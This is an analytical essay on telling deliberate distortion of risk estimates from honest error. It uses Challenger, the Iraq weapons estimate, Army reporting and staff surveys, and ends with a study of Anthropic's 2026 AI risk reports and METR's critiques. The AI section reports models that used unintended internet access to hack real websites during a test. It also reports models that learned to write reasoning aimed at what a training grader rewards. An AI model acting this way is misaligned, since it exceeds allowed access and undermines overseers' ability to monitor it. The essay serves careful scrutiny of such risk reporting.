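After years with the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that managers had mostly followed the safety rules and that their idea of an acceptable risk had gradually changed. She called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that a group comes to treat as normal something its own standards once classed as a fault. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule.

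In the process she describes, a booster comes back with damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers investigate and find a reason to tolerate it, such as that the erosion was shallow and a second seal stood behind the first. They record the risk as acceptable, the next flight lands safely, and the damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next case. After several rounds, they had formally accepted a kind of damage that should never have occurred. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in those reviews, so on the last evening they were arguing against a position they had helped to establish.

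The engineers' argument that evening was also weaker than it could have been. They pointed to serious seal damage on the coldest flight, but a flight at 75°F had also had damage, so NASA's managers could reply that temperature did not seem to matter. Nobody compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. All four earlier flights with joints colder than 65°F had seal damage, compared with only 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4%. The evidence against launching was in the files, but the managers did not see this comparison, and they could have sincerely thought the engineers' case was inconclusive.

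Others put more weight on pressure. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's approval and later gave his account in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). Boisjoly testified that NASA normally expected a contractor to prove that a launch was safe, but that this time the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan accepts that there was pressure, but argues that people had absorbed the schedule so thoroughly into their ordinary judgement that they no longer noticed when they traded safety for it. If she is right, much of what looks like distortion was motivated reasoning shared by a whole organisation.

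The managers were probably sincere about the risk. An explosion on live television would have hurt them far more than another day's delay, and anyone who privately expected the seals to fail would hardly have launched seven people to please a customer. McDonald's and Boisjoly's evidence is the best reply to this, because managers who make it hard for anyone to show them a danger can stay sincere for a long time.

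The silence towards senior officials is a separate matter, because a manager can honestly think a risk is low and still know that he is not telling his superiors that the contractor's engineers disagree. NASA's booster managers said they had resolved the question at their own level, as the rules allowed, and Vaughan largely accepts this. But the officials above them had to decide whether to launch, and would surely have wanted to know about the disagreement.

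### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a national estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in about three weeks. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March. Inspectors then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

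This time the rewards favoured a high estimate. President Bush's administration was arguing publicly for confronting Iraq. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 and failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001. Like the engineer who ordered too many pumps, an analyst could expect a missed weapon to do far more harm than a false alarm.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the evidence behind them. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, although several Democratic members disagreed. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. It too found that political pressure had not altered those judgements,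 and all the analysts it asked said the same. But as in the Central Command inquiry, the investigators found an atmosphere that discouraged doubt.

These findings rest heavily on analysts' accounts of their own thinking, and people are poor at judging what influenced them. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment, for example, greatly underestimated how far their role had swayed them. The analysts' answers are good evidence that nobody ordered them to change a judgement, but much weaker evidence that pressure had no effect.

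Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that the pressure was indirect. Leaders can politicise intelligence without giving orders, by letting analysts know which answers are welcome. He expects them to do this when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and want the agencies' authority behind it. Rovner in effect applies an incentive test to the estimates on Iraq. In his account, they were fairly cautious until 2002 and became more certain as the administration made its case for war, without enough new information to justify the change.

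Two documents support him. In February 2003, the day before the secretary of state presented the American case to the United Nations, an official questioned the reliability of "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who was the main source on mobile biological laboratories. A CIA manager replied by email that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that the people in power probably did not much care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The other document is the public version of the estimate, which left out most of the dissenting views and many phrases that marked statements as judgements. The public therefore read something more certain than the agencies had written for the government. Comparing the two versions shows the distortion, although whoever made the cuts might have thought he was only simplifying.

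The weak point in Rovner's test is that the information also changed. The agencies had raised their assessment of Iraq's biological programme in December 2000, before Bush took office, largely because of Curveball. In 2001, they learned that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for parts of a nuclear programme. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were for rockets, but the purchase was still new information.

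### Plausible assumptions that nobody tested

Robert Jervis (2010), a political scientist who had studied intelligence failures for the CIA, thought the error was mostly sincere. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, he argues that analysts began with the reasonable assumption that Saddam Hussein still had chemical weapons. This was the simplest explanation, since he had used them before, had hidden his programmes from inspectors, and had endured years of sanctions instead of proving that the weapons were gone.

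Analysts then interpreted everything else using that assumption. They took an ambiguous lorry near a depot as a sign of chemical weapons activity, and the lack of direct evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. They seldom asked what they would expect to see if the assumption were false. Few seriously considered that Saddam might have destroyed the weapons and still wanted Iran to fear them, which turned out to be close to the truth. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but might not have changed their conclusion, because it was still the most likely one on the evidence available.

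He had two good reasons to doubt that pressure explained the error. First, the administration also pressed hard for evidence of a working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but CIA analysts mostly refused to supply it. If analysts had yielded to pressure on weapons, they should have yielded on this too. Second, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, also believed that Iraq had some forbidden weapons, although their governments had nothing to gain from saying so.

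That second comparison is weaker than it seems, because the services shared sources. German intelligence had supplied Curveball's reports.

Most analysts, then, probably believed that Iraq had weapons, and pressure probably made them surer than they should have been. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites, including some that American intelligence had suggested, and found no stockpiles. The agencies still did not formally reconsider their estimate before the invasion, and this is the hardest fact to reconcile with simple honest error. Jervis's untested assumption can explain it, since analysts who expect concealment will expect inspectors to find nothing. Rovner's account, in which nobody wanted to reopen a question that the president had already answered, can also explain it.

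### How far each kind of evidence goes

The most useful document in these three cases is one that sets a limit on the answer before anyone has weighed the evidence. Honest organisations rarely produce one. They often contain two groups with different numbers, because engineers and managers see different parts of a problem and weigh them differently. An error shared by agencies with opposite interests is more common when the error is honest. The figures below are guesses, and their order is easier to defend than their size. They assume that a leader starts with a 20% probability of deliberate distortion and has learned only the one fact:

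| Finding | Likelihood under distortion compared with honesty | Probability of distortion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A stated ceiling, and staff who privately believed a higher number (Vietnam) | 20 times | 83% |
| Two groups with much the same data and very different numbers (*Challenger*) | 1.5 times | 27% |
| The same error in agencies with different interests (Iraq) | Half | 11% |

A leader who finds two conflicting numbers can interpret them better by asking when each group learned of the other's figure and how it replied. If NASA's managers had received the engineers' 1 in 100 in writing and answered with test data, they would look sincere. If they had answered that Congress would never accept that figure, the case would look much more like Vietnam, but Feynman found neither kind of reply.

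If France and Germany had reached their conclusion about Iraq entirely from their own sources, their agreement would be stronger evidence of honest error than the table indicates.

### Disasters are a selected sample

All three cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often subordinates distort their estimates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 risky decisions rest on distorted estimates. If disaster follows 10% of those and 2% of the other 900, there will be 10 disasters after distorted estimates and 18 after honest ones. An investigator who studies only disasters will find distortion in 36% of them, although it affected only 10% of all the decisions. If books and films favor cases with damning documents, and cover all 10 of the distorted cases but only 6 of the honest ones, distortion will appear in 63% of the cases they cover.

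Selecting cases that ended in disaster also makes ordinary habits look deadly. Before *Challenger*, seven flights had returned safely with damage to the same booster joints. If NASA had redesigned the joint in 1985, nobody would have written a famous book about those flights, though the managers would have reasoned the same way. Many organisations presumably live with known faults for years without an accident. Vaughan's account of one disaster shows how accepting a fault can lead to an accident, but it can't show how often that happens.

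Exaggerated risks are even easier to miss. When a leader cancels a project because of an inflated estimate, nobody can prove that the predicted accident would not have happened if the project had gone ahead. The world learned that the Iraq estimate was too high only because an army occupied the country and inspectors searched it. A company will seldom get such a check on a risk it decided not to take.

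A leader who wants to know how common distortion is among her own staff should therefore choose the cases before she knows how they turn out. She could pick twenty risk decisions at random each year, keep the drafts, messages and data behind them, and have someone read those records as closely as an inquiry would after a disaster. Most of the twenty will be unremarkable, and she needs those to learn what the records of honest teams look like.

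## What reporters say when they are asked in confidence

A leader can also ask people whether they report what they believe. Surveys and confidential interviews can uncover beliefs that nobody wrote down, and they cover ordinary projects as well as the ones that ended in an inquiry. But the answers are useful only if people trust that they are confidential and know their own motives. Someone who has convinced himself that a low estimate is right will sincerely say that he never understates a risk.

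### How often project managers slant their reports

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers slanted their status reports 60% of the time, and more than two-thirds of the slanted reports made the project look better than it was. The magazine describes the study as a review of the managers' records, but records alone don't show what a manager privately thought, so the 60% figure probably depends on what the managers said about themselves.

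A leader who knows how often managers slant their reports still can't tell how many wrong reports are deliberate, because managers also misjudge their projects. *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting* (Snow and Keil, 2002) combines the two problems in a two-stage model. The manager first forms a possibly mistaken view of the project and then reports that view, perhaps with a slant.

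Suppose 100 projects are in serious trouble and deserve a red rating on a scale of red, yellow and green. Their managers believe 70 are red, 25 yellow and 5 green. Whichever colour they believe, they report it 40% of the time, one colour better 40% of the time and one colour worse 20% of the time. These rates roughly match the 2007 study. When the scale has no better or worse colour, they report the one they believe.

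| What the manager thinks | Reports red | Reports yellow | Reports green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (70) | 42 | 28 | 0 |
| Yellow (25) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Green (5) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All 100 | 47 | 39 | 14 |

Managers report only 47 failing projects to the leader as "red", although they know that 70 are failing. If she later discovers that a project reported as "yellow" was really red, there is a 72% chance (28 in 39) that its manager knew. Ten of the 14 "green" reports combine error and distortion, because the managers wrongly thought the projects were yellow and then reported them as green.

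These results depend heavily on how well managers judge their projects. If they thought only 40 of the projects were red, 40 yellow and 20 green, the 72% would fall to 44%. A leader therefore needs to know how often her managers make honest mistakes before she can interpret a survey of how often they slant their reports.

Surveys also suggest where distortion is more likely. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information-systems professionals on government projects, found more slanted reporting on projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. This fits Flyvbjerg's rule of thumb that politics matters most in big strategic projects. MIT Sloan Management Review describes another survey in which project managers with less trust in the executive above them misreported more.

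That last result makes surveys harder to interpret, because people who don't trust their superiors probably don't trust a promise of confidentiality either. Suppose 40% of managers slant their reports in a fearful department and 20% do in a friendly one. If half of those in the fearful department admit it and 90% of those in the friendly one do, the survey will show nearly the same rate in both, 20% and 18%.

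### Officers who certified the impossible

A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that the Army required a total of 297 days of training from its companies, but company commanders had only 256 days available. Commanders who reported that their soldiers had completed everything could not all have been telling the truth. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, asked officers how they dealt with such demands.

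Wong and Gerras, both former Army officers, talked with scores of officers at five places. They spoke to captains, majors and former brigade commanders, and to Pentagon staff who received the reports. Officers typically began by denying that they had ever reported anything false. After about 20 minutes, they began to mention "fudging" and "checking the box", and then admitted more freely to false reporting. One captain described how the smartest soldier in a squad of nine would take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if anyone told him to move them.

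A short questionnaire would probably have recorded only the denials. In an Army survey of more than 20,000 people, 93% said that the Army's values, which include honor and integrity, lined up well with their own. Wong and Gerras attribute the contrast to what psychologists call ethical fading, when people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer who has signed hundreds of pointless forms no longer thinks of a false signature as a lie. A leader should therefore ask "Did this training take place?" rather than "Do you report honestly?"

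Many of the people who received the reports knew they were unreliable. "Nobody believes the data", one staff officer said. But the recipients couldn't know which reports to discount, because officers disagreed about which ones were trivial enough to falsify. Some thought it acceptable to hide the accidental firing of a weapon, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

Some of the false reports concerned real dangers. After a bomb injured two lieutenants, a captain changed the recorded distance between the blast and one of them to keep that lieutenant from being evacuated for a possible brain injury and leaving the soldiers without a leader. A colonel said that ratings of allied forces fell when a new American unit arrived to work with them and rose when it was about to leave. The forces may have improved in between, but the colonel's explanation was that "everyone wanted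 to believe what they wanted to believe", which sounds more like motivated reasoning than lying.

*Lying to Ourselves* can't show how common false reporting is, because it doesn't state how many officers took part, how Wong and Gerras chose them or what share admitted anything. Interviewers who keep pressing may also get exaggerated stories, especially when officers talk in front of one another. The officers' accounts of their motives deserve less trust than their accounts of their actions. Their most basic excuse was that the demands were unreasonable or "dumb", and they often added that they had lied to help their soldiers or complete the mission. But one officer pointed out that no commander wants to be the only one who truthfully reports 85%.

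### Protecting each answer with a coin

Randomised response lets people admit something without revealing it to the person who asks. Suppose a leader wants to know how many of her staff, in the past year, reported a risk as lower than they believed it was. Each person flips a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and everyone else answers truthfully.

If 65% answer "yes", about 50 of those percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who got tails, and 15 out of 50 is 30%. So about 30% of the staff understated a risk:

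share who did it = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1

The leader can't tell which "yes" answers are confessions. Someone who answers "yes" has a 46% chance of having understated a risk, compared with an average of 30%, but is still more likely not to have.

The coin makes the estimate much less precise. With a true share of 30%, the leader needs about 4.3 times as many people as she would if everyone answered a direct question honestly. For a random sample from a large workforce, the margins of error at 95% confidence are:

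| People asked | Direct question, if all are honest | Coin method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 percentage points | ±42 percentage points |
| 100 | ±9 | ±19 |
| 400 | ±4 | ±9 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±6 |

The method is nearly useless in a team of 20. Even if nobody had understated a risk, 13 or more people (65%) would get heads and answer "yes" about 13% of the time. Among 200 people, chance alone would produce at least 65% "yes" answers less than once in 10,000 times.

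But people don't always answer a direct question honestly. If 30% of people have understated a risk and half of them would deny it, a direct question will give an estimate of about 15%, and asking more people won't correct this. In that case, the coin method has the smaller typical error once the leader asks more than about 35 people.

The coin-flip method still depends on people following the instructions. An honest engineer who gets heads may dislike saying "yes" to something she never did. If one in ten of the people who get heads says "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers drops from 65% to 60%, and the estimated share who did it falls from 30% to 20%.

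### Letting employees bet

Some companies have tried to learn what employees privately believe by setting up prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if something happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at roughly 70%. An employee who expects a delay can profit by selling at that price, without contradicting her manager in a meeting.

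In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third large company. The stakes were small. Google, for example, gave employees play money and converted their winnings into tickets for a quarterly raffle with $10,000 in prizes.

At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had a mean squared error about a quarter lower than that of the company's own experts, which makes the typical error about 14% smaller. The comparison covered only 13 weeks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. A 2013 version of the article gives improvements of 27% at Google and 8% to 9% at the third company, neither of which was likely to be chance. But the experts there had only helped to set the ranges that people bet on, and may have put in less effort than Ford's forecasters.

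Google's employees were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that when a contract's price implied an even chance of finishing on time, the real chance was about 25%. The employees were not significantly too optimistic about product quality or demand. Across all topics, contracts on the best outcomes were overpriced by about 21 percentage points when the records begin in April 2005, but this bias had disappeared by their end in September 2007.

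Employees may have bet on their own projects to impress management, or they may have sincerely expected to finish. They were most optimistic about outcomes they controlled, and people working on a project and their friends tended to bet on its success. Both facts fit a deliberate attempt to influence management. However, a 2% rise in Google's share price raised the price of good outcomes by 3 to 4 points the next day, and it is hard to see why that would make anyone exaggerate on purpose. New employees were also more optimistic, and the bias had gone by 2007, when employees presumably still wanted to impress management. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence and inexperience all played a part, but the decline in bias looks mostly like people learning.

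Betting doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ford's employees also bet on which new car features focus groups would like, and during the two weeks that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study, the employees badly overrated features that had only lukewarm support among their colleagues. A bet on a rare disaster might never pay out, so a leader would have to run the market on more common warning signs instead.

Leaders may also dislike a market's forecast. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. Another executive said at a company meeting that the betting had embarrassed management into changing its plans, and Google filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project.

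In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes launching a second prediction market at Google in 2020 and trying to interest the managers who forecast the company's need for computers and data centres. Most accepted that it would make their forecasts more accurate, but accuracy was not their top priority. Schwarz also recalls that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT surprised most of the employees close to Google's own language models much less than it surprised management.

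### Comparing signed and anonymous estimates

A small team can give its estimates twice, once signed and once anonymously. Suppose twelve engineers' signed estimates of a failure rate average 1%, and their anonymous estimates average 3%. If they learned nothing new in between, the obvious explanation is that signing lowered the estimates by two percentage points. This is a form of incentive test, because the engineers can't suffer personally for an anonymous answer.

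The gap can have other causes. If only some engineers reply to the anonymous survey, the most worried may be more likely to reply. An engineer who wants more testing may also exaggerate the risk when nobody can hold him to his answer. The leader can solve the first problem by getting both estimates from everyone. She can reduce the second by asking for reasons, although in a team of twelve the reasons may reveal who wrote them.

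The signed and anonymous estimates can agree and still both be wrong, as with the paid private estimates in the laboratory. The engineers may share a mistaken belief, or they may doubt that the survey is anonymous and repeat their official figures to be safe.

Two deliberate distortions can cancel out. If one engineer believes the risk is 2% but signs 4%, and another believes it is 4% but signs 2%, the signed estimates and the confidential ones will each contain one 2% and one 4%. The two sets will match even though neither engineer signed what he believed.

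Agreement among many anonymous estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because colleagues influence one another. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) reports that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated trades. If ten engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average estimate is only about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates. Anthropic has the same problem when it surveys its staff about its AI models. A leader can check how independent the estimates are by asking each person which test results they have seen themselves.

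## Staff judgements and test scores in AI developers' risk reports

AI developers publish estimates of how dangerous their own models are. As the models become too capable for the available tests to measure, these estimates depend more on employees' judgement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents and argues for its estimates in risk reports. Its February 2026 report is the best case to study because outsiders know what Anthropic asked its staff, how they first answered, which answers changed, and what a critical reviewer thought of the result.

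### From a test score to a published rating

A risk estimate starts with tests of what a new model can do. The developer compares the scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. If the scores don't show clearly whether the model has reached the threshold, the developer asks employees who have used the model for their judgement. A few people then draft the risk report, colleagues review it, and senior managers decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

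*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors for the main report and two other people for the internal review. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August, sent it to an internal team and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and then edited it in response to their comments (Anthropic, 2025). In October it published the report together with the internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An investigator who had both the August draft and the final version could count the edits that made the risk look smaller, as the Inspector General did at Central Command.

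Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for preparing risk reports, redacting them and choosing outside reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi describes a further review before employees start using a new model widely. This review is much shorter than the main one and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. It relies largely on tests of earlier versions of the model, so even an honest team could easily misjudge the risk of the version its colleagues will use.

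### Why a developer might want a lower or a higher number

The obvious pressure is to understate a model's risk. A model that crosses a threshold may miss its release date while a competitor's goes on sale, and the safeguards cost money. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, if a model can automate research, Anthropic is committed to pursuing goals such as experimental projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. GovAI adds that Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments", so crossing the threshold burdens the company less than it would if they were binding.

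Developers also have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do. Customers pay for capable models, and thezvi points out that showing what is possible and profitable attracts investment. A company that describes a grave danger may also get more attention from lawmakers, and its safety staff may get a bigger budget.

A developer benefits when customers think its model is highly capable and regulators think it is far below the threshold. A leader can therefore compare what a team tells different audiences about the same ability. For example, 16 Anthropic employees surveyed for the February 2026 risk report estimated how much Claude raised their productivity. Their median estimate was 100%, or twice as much work in the same time. Anthropic noted that this was lower than in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. Employees playing down the model when safeguards were at stake could explain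 the difference, but so could surveying people who used the model less.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate research and development. The worry is that AI that does its own research could improve so fast that people lose control of it, or that its owner gains a dangerous amount of power. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe in either way "very low" because it believed the model could not yet automate this research.

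Its tests gave little support for that belief. The model solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a standard set of software tasks, but it scored at or near the top on most of an internal set of research tasks. It scored 0.613 on a second internal set, whose designer had judged that a model scoring below 0.6 was not yet equivalent to an entry-level researcher. That test could therefore no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to one.

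A score of 0.613 is some evidence that the testers were honest, because a team determined to stay below 0.6 could probably have found a task to rescore when the margin was so small. But the team had less reason to do this than it seems, because exceeding 0.6 didn't trigger the safeguards. Anthropic relied on its staff survey instead.

The survey asked 16 technical employees whether, within three months, better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, not just enthusiasts. It reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold of a better than 50% chance. Employees said the model could not manage a vague task by itself for a week and did not know enough about the company to set priorities.

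But five of the 16 had first given a different answer, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Anthropic had contacted the five and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

### What METR objected to

METR examined this part of the report with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. In May 2026 it published two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood in April and the other allowing for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. In both, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

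The most serious flaw was in the answer options. The lowest, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought the chance was 1%. Even if everyone answered honestly, a leader couldn't tell from the survey which of these they believed. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

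The wording also favoured a low answer. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the tier of stricter safeguards that a high answer could trigger, and employees read at the start that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on those safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but Anthropic had shown it only summaries of the exchanges.

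Following up with only one side distorts the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose that 40 out of 100 employees think a model meets a threshold, but one in five on each side misreads the question and gives the opposite of their real view. Then 44 will say yes, because 32 mean it and 12 say it by mistake. If the company speaks to everyone again and corrects the mistakes, the count falls to the true figure of 40. If it speaks only to those who said yes, it corrects those 12 mistakes but misses the eight employees who meant yes and said no. The count then falls to 32, which is further from the truth than the original 44.

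One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question.

These flaws are evidence of different things:

| Flaw | METR's grade | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
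| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Error. The options fitted Anthropic's threshold but could not support a rating of "very low" |
| The wording leaned towards ruling the ability out | Minor | Motivated reasoning. The people who wrote it seem to have expected that answer |
| Only employees with higher answers were questioned again | Minor | Motivated reasoning, since Anthropic disclosed the practice |
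| A missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Possibly distortion, because somebody at Anthropic knew the answer was missing |
| The risk report left out that the improvements to tools were meant to be "modest" | Minor | Error. It slightly overstated what employees had ruled out |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Neither. A small survey is imprecise in both directions |
| Anthropic relied on employees' sense of how much AI helps them | Significant | Error, and a common one |

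The missing answer comes closest to a false statement, but it is weak evidence of intent to mislead. Changing "none of 16" to "none of the 15 who answered" would hardly have affected the conclusion, so there was little to gain by hiding the omission. Anthropic also told METR about it, which a team hiding it on purpose would have been less likely to do.

The flaws in the questions and the summary all made the risk look smaller. This pattern is weaker evidence of deliberate distortion than it looks, partly because METR was checking a claim that the risk was very low, so it had more reason to look for flaws that undermined the claim than for flaws that made the model look too capable. The flaws also aren't independent, because people who expect a model to fall short will bring that expectation to writing the heading, choosing the follow-ups and reading an unclear reply. Overall, the record fits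 motivated reasoning better than a plan to mislead.

METR's other significant objections were to the argument itself. It said that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. It also said that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without arguing for this.

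Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't have this ability, since many users would have tried and some would have publicised a success. A similar record would be much weaker evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the risk that the same model would secretly undermine its users' work, also relied partly on several weeks of use without a major incident.

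Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review or remove sensitive information from it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models.

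A veto can still distort what the public learns. If four out of ten reviews are critical and developers block half of those, readers will see two critical reviews out of eight. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften the wording. Neither seems to have happened with the review of the February report, which was harsh. METR has since obtained better terms. The companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve publication, though they could withdraw or have information redacted.

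### How badly honest developers judge AI's help

An investigator needs to know how wrong employees' estimates would be if everyone were sincere. METR's own 2025 trial provides one estimate of this error. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

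The programmers had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating AI's help, so most of their overestimate was probably sincere error. METR cited this overestimate when it doubted that Anthropic's employees could judge how AI affected their work. If the median employee overrated AI's help by the same proportion as the programmers did, a reported doubling of output would be an increase of about a third. An earlier Anthropic survey, in which employees reported a 50% productivity boost, has the same weakness.

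This error would make the model look more capable than it is, so correcting it would support Anthropic's conclusion. But the survey's main question was what the model could do after three more months of work on its tools. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of a model they had not used for long, and such guesses could be wrong in either direction.

The 2025 results are also out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or withheld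 tasks they didn't want to do without it.

The first trial shows how wrong sincere people can be, but a developer can't use its results to correct employees' self-assessments in 2026. Nobody knows whether those self-assessments have improved along with the tools. The developer could find out by timing a random sample of its own tasks with and without AI, though the follow-up shows that this gets harder once people depend on AI.

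### The next survey and the August report

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026. According to the model's system card, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the employees, as had happened in February, but it did not do so this time.

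The first answers in the two surveys were similar. Five of 16 employees gave one of the higher answers about Opus 4.6, and four or five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reported no higher answers in February and several in the spring. The main difference was whether it had questioned people again, but a leader who saw only the published results would think that opinion had shifted sharply.

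By August, Anthropic had also changed the comparison. It now argued that its models could not substitute for its entire research staff, a much higher threshold than one entry-level researcher. The higher threshold may be closer to the real danger, since replacing a few junior researchers would not start a runaway acceleration. But thezvi reports that substantial numbers of engineers were by then saying a model might fully replace junior staff within months. Under the old comparison, Anthropic would have had difficulty continuing to rule the ability out. Changing a threshold as models approach it can be an honest correction or a way to avoid the consequences of crossing it. To tell which, an investigator would find out when someone first proposed the change and what the latest scores were that day.

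The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions where it could do great harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. During one of Anthropic's tests, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when it reviewed its records after a similar failure at OpenAI.

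According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported a "very low" risk rating, but raised the rating because it had become less certain. This is some evidence of sincerity, since a developer that wanted to look safe would not volunteer a worse rating. The evidence isn't strong, because the incidents were public and "very low" would have been hard to defend.

Anthropic also later raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It had discovered that, over eleven months, about 133 million exchanges with contractors had bypassed the filters meant to block help with such weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, the February rating was an honest error. An investigator could check by finding the first message that mentioned the missing filter.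 If an engineer had reported it in January, the investigator would need to find out who read that message before February.

A company can also be sincerely wrong in the same way several times. Anthropic monitors the reasoning that its models write before they answer. If the system that scores a model during training can see this reasoning, the model may learn to write what earns a good score, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic admitted that this had happened in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview, and in smaller shares for several other models. It had earlier believed that it had removed almost all the causes, but then it found more. After repeated mistakes in the same direction, a careful team should assume that it has missed others. If Anthropic had known this history and still written that the problem was solved, the claim would be harder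 to defend as sincere.

The reports disclose enough embarrassing information that a general policy of hiding bad news seems unlikely. But readers can't tell what share of its failures Anthropic disclosed. thezvi was reassured on the assumption that the company hadn't left out the worst ones.

### Ratings without numbers

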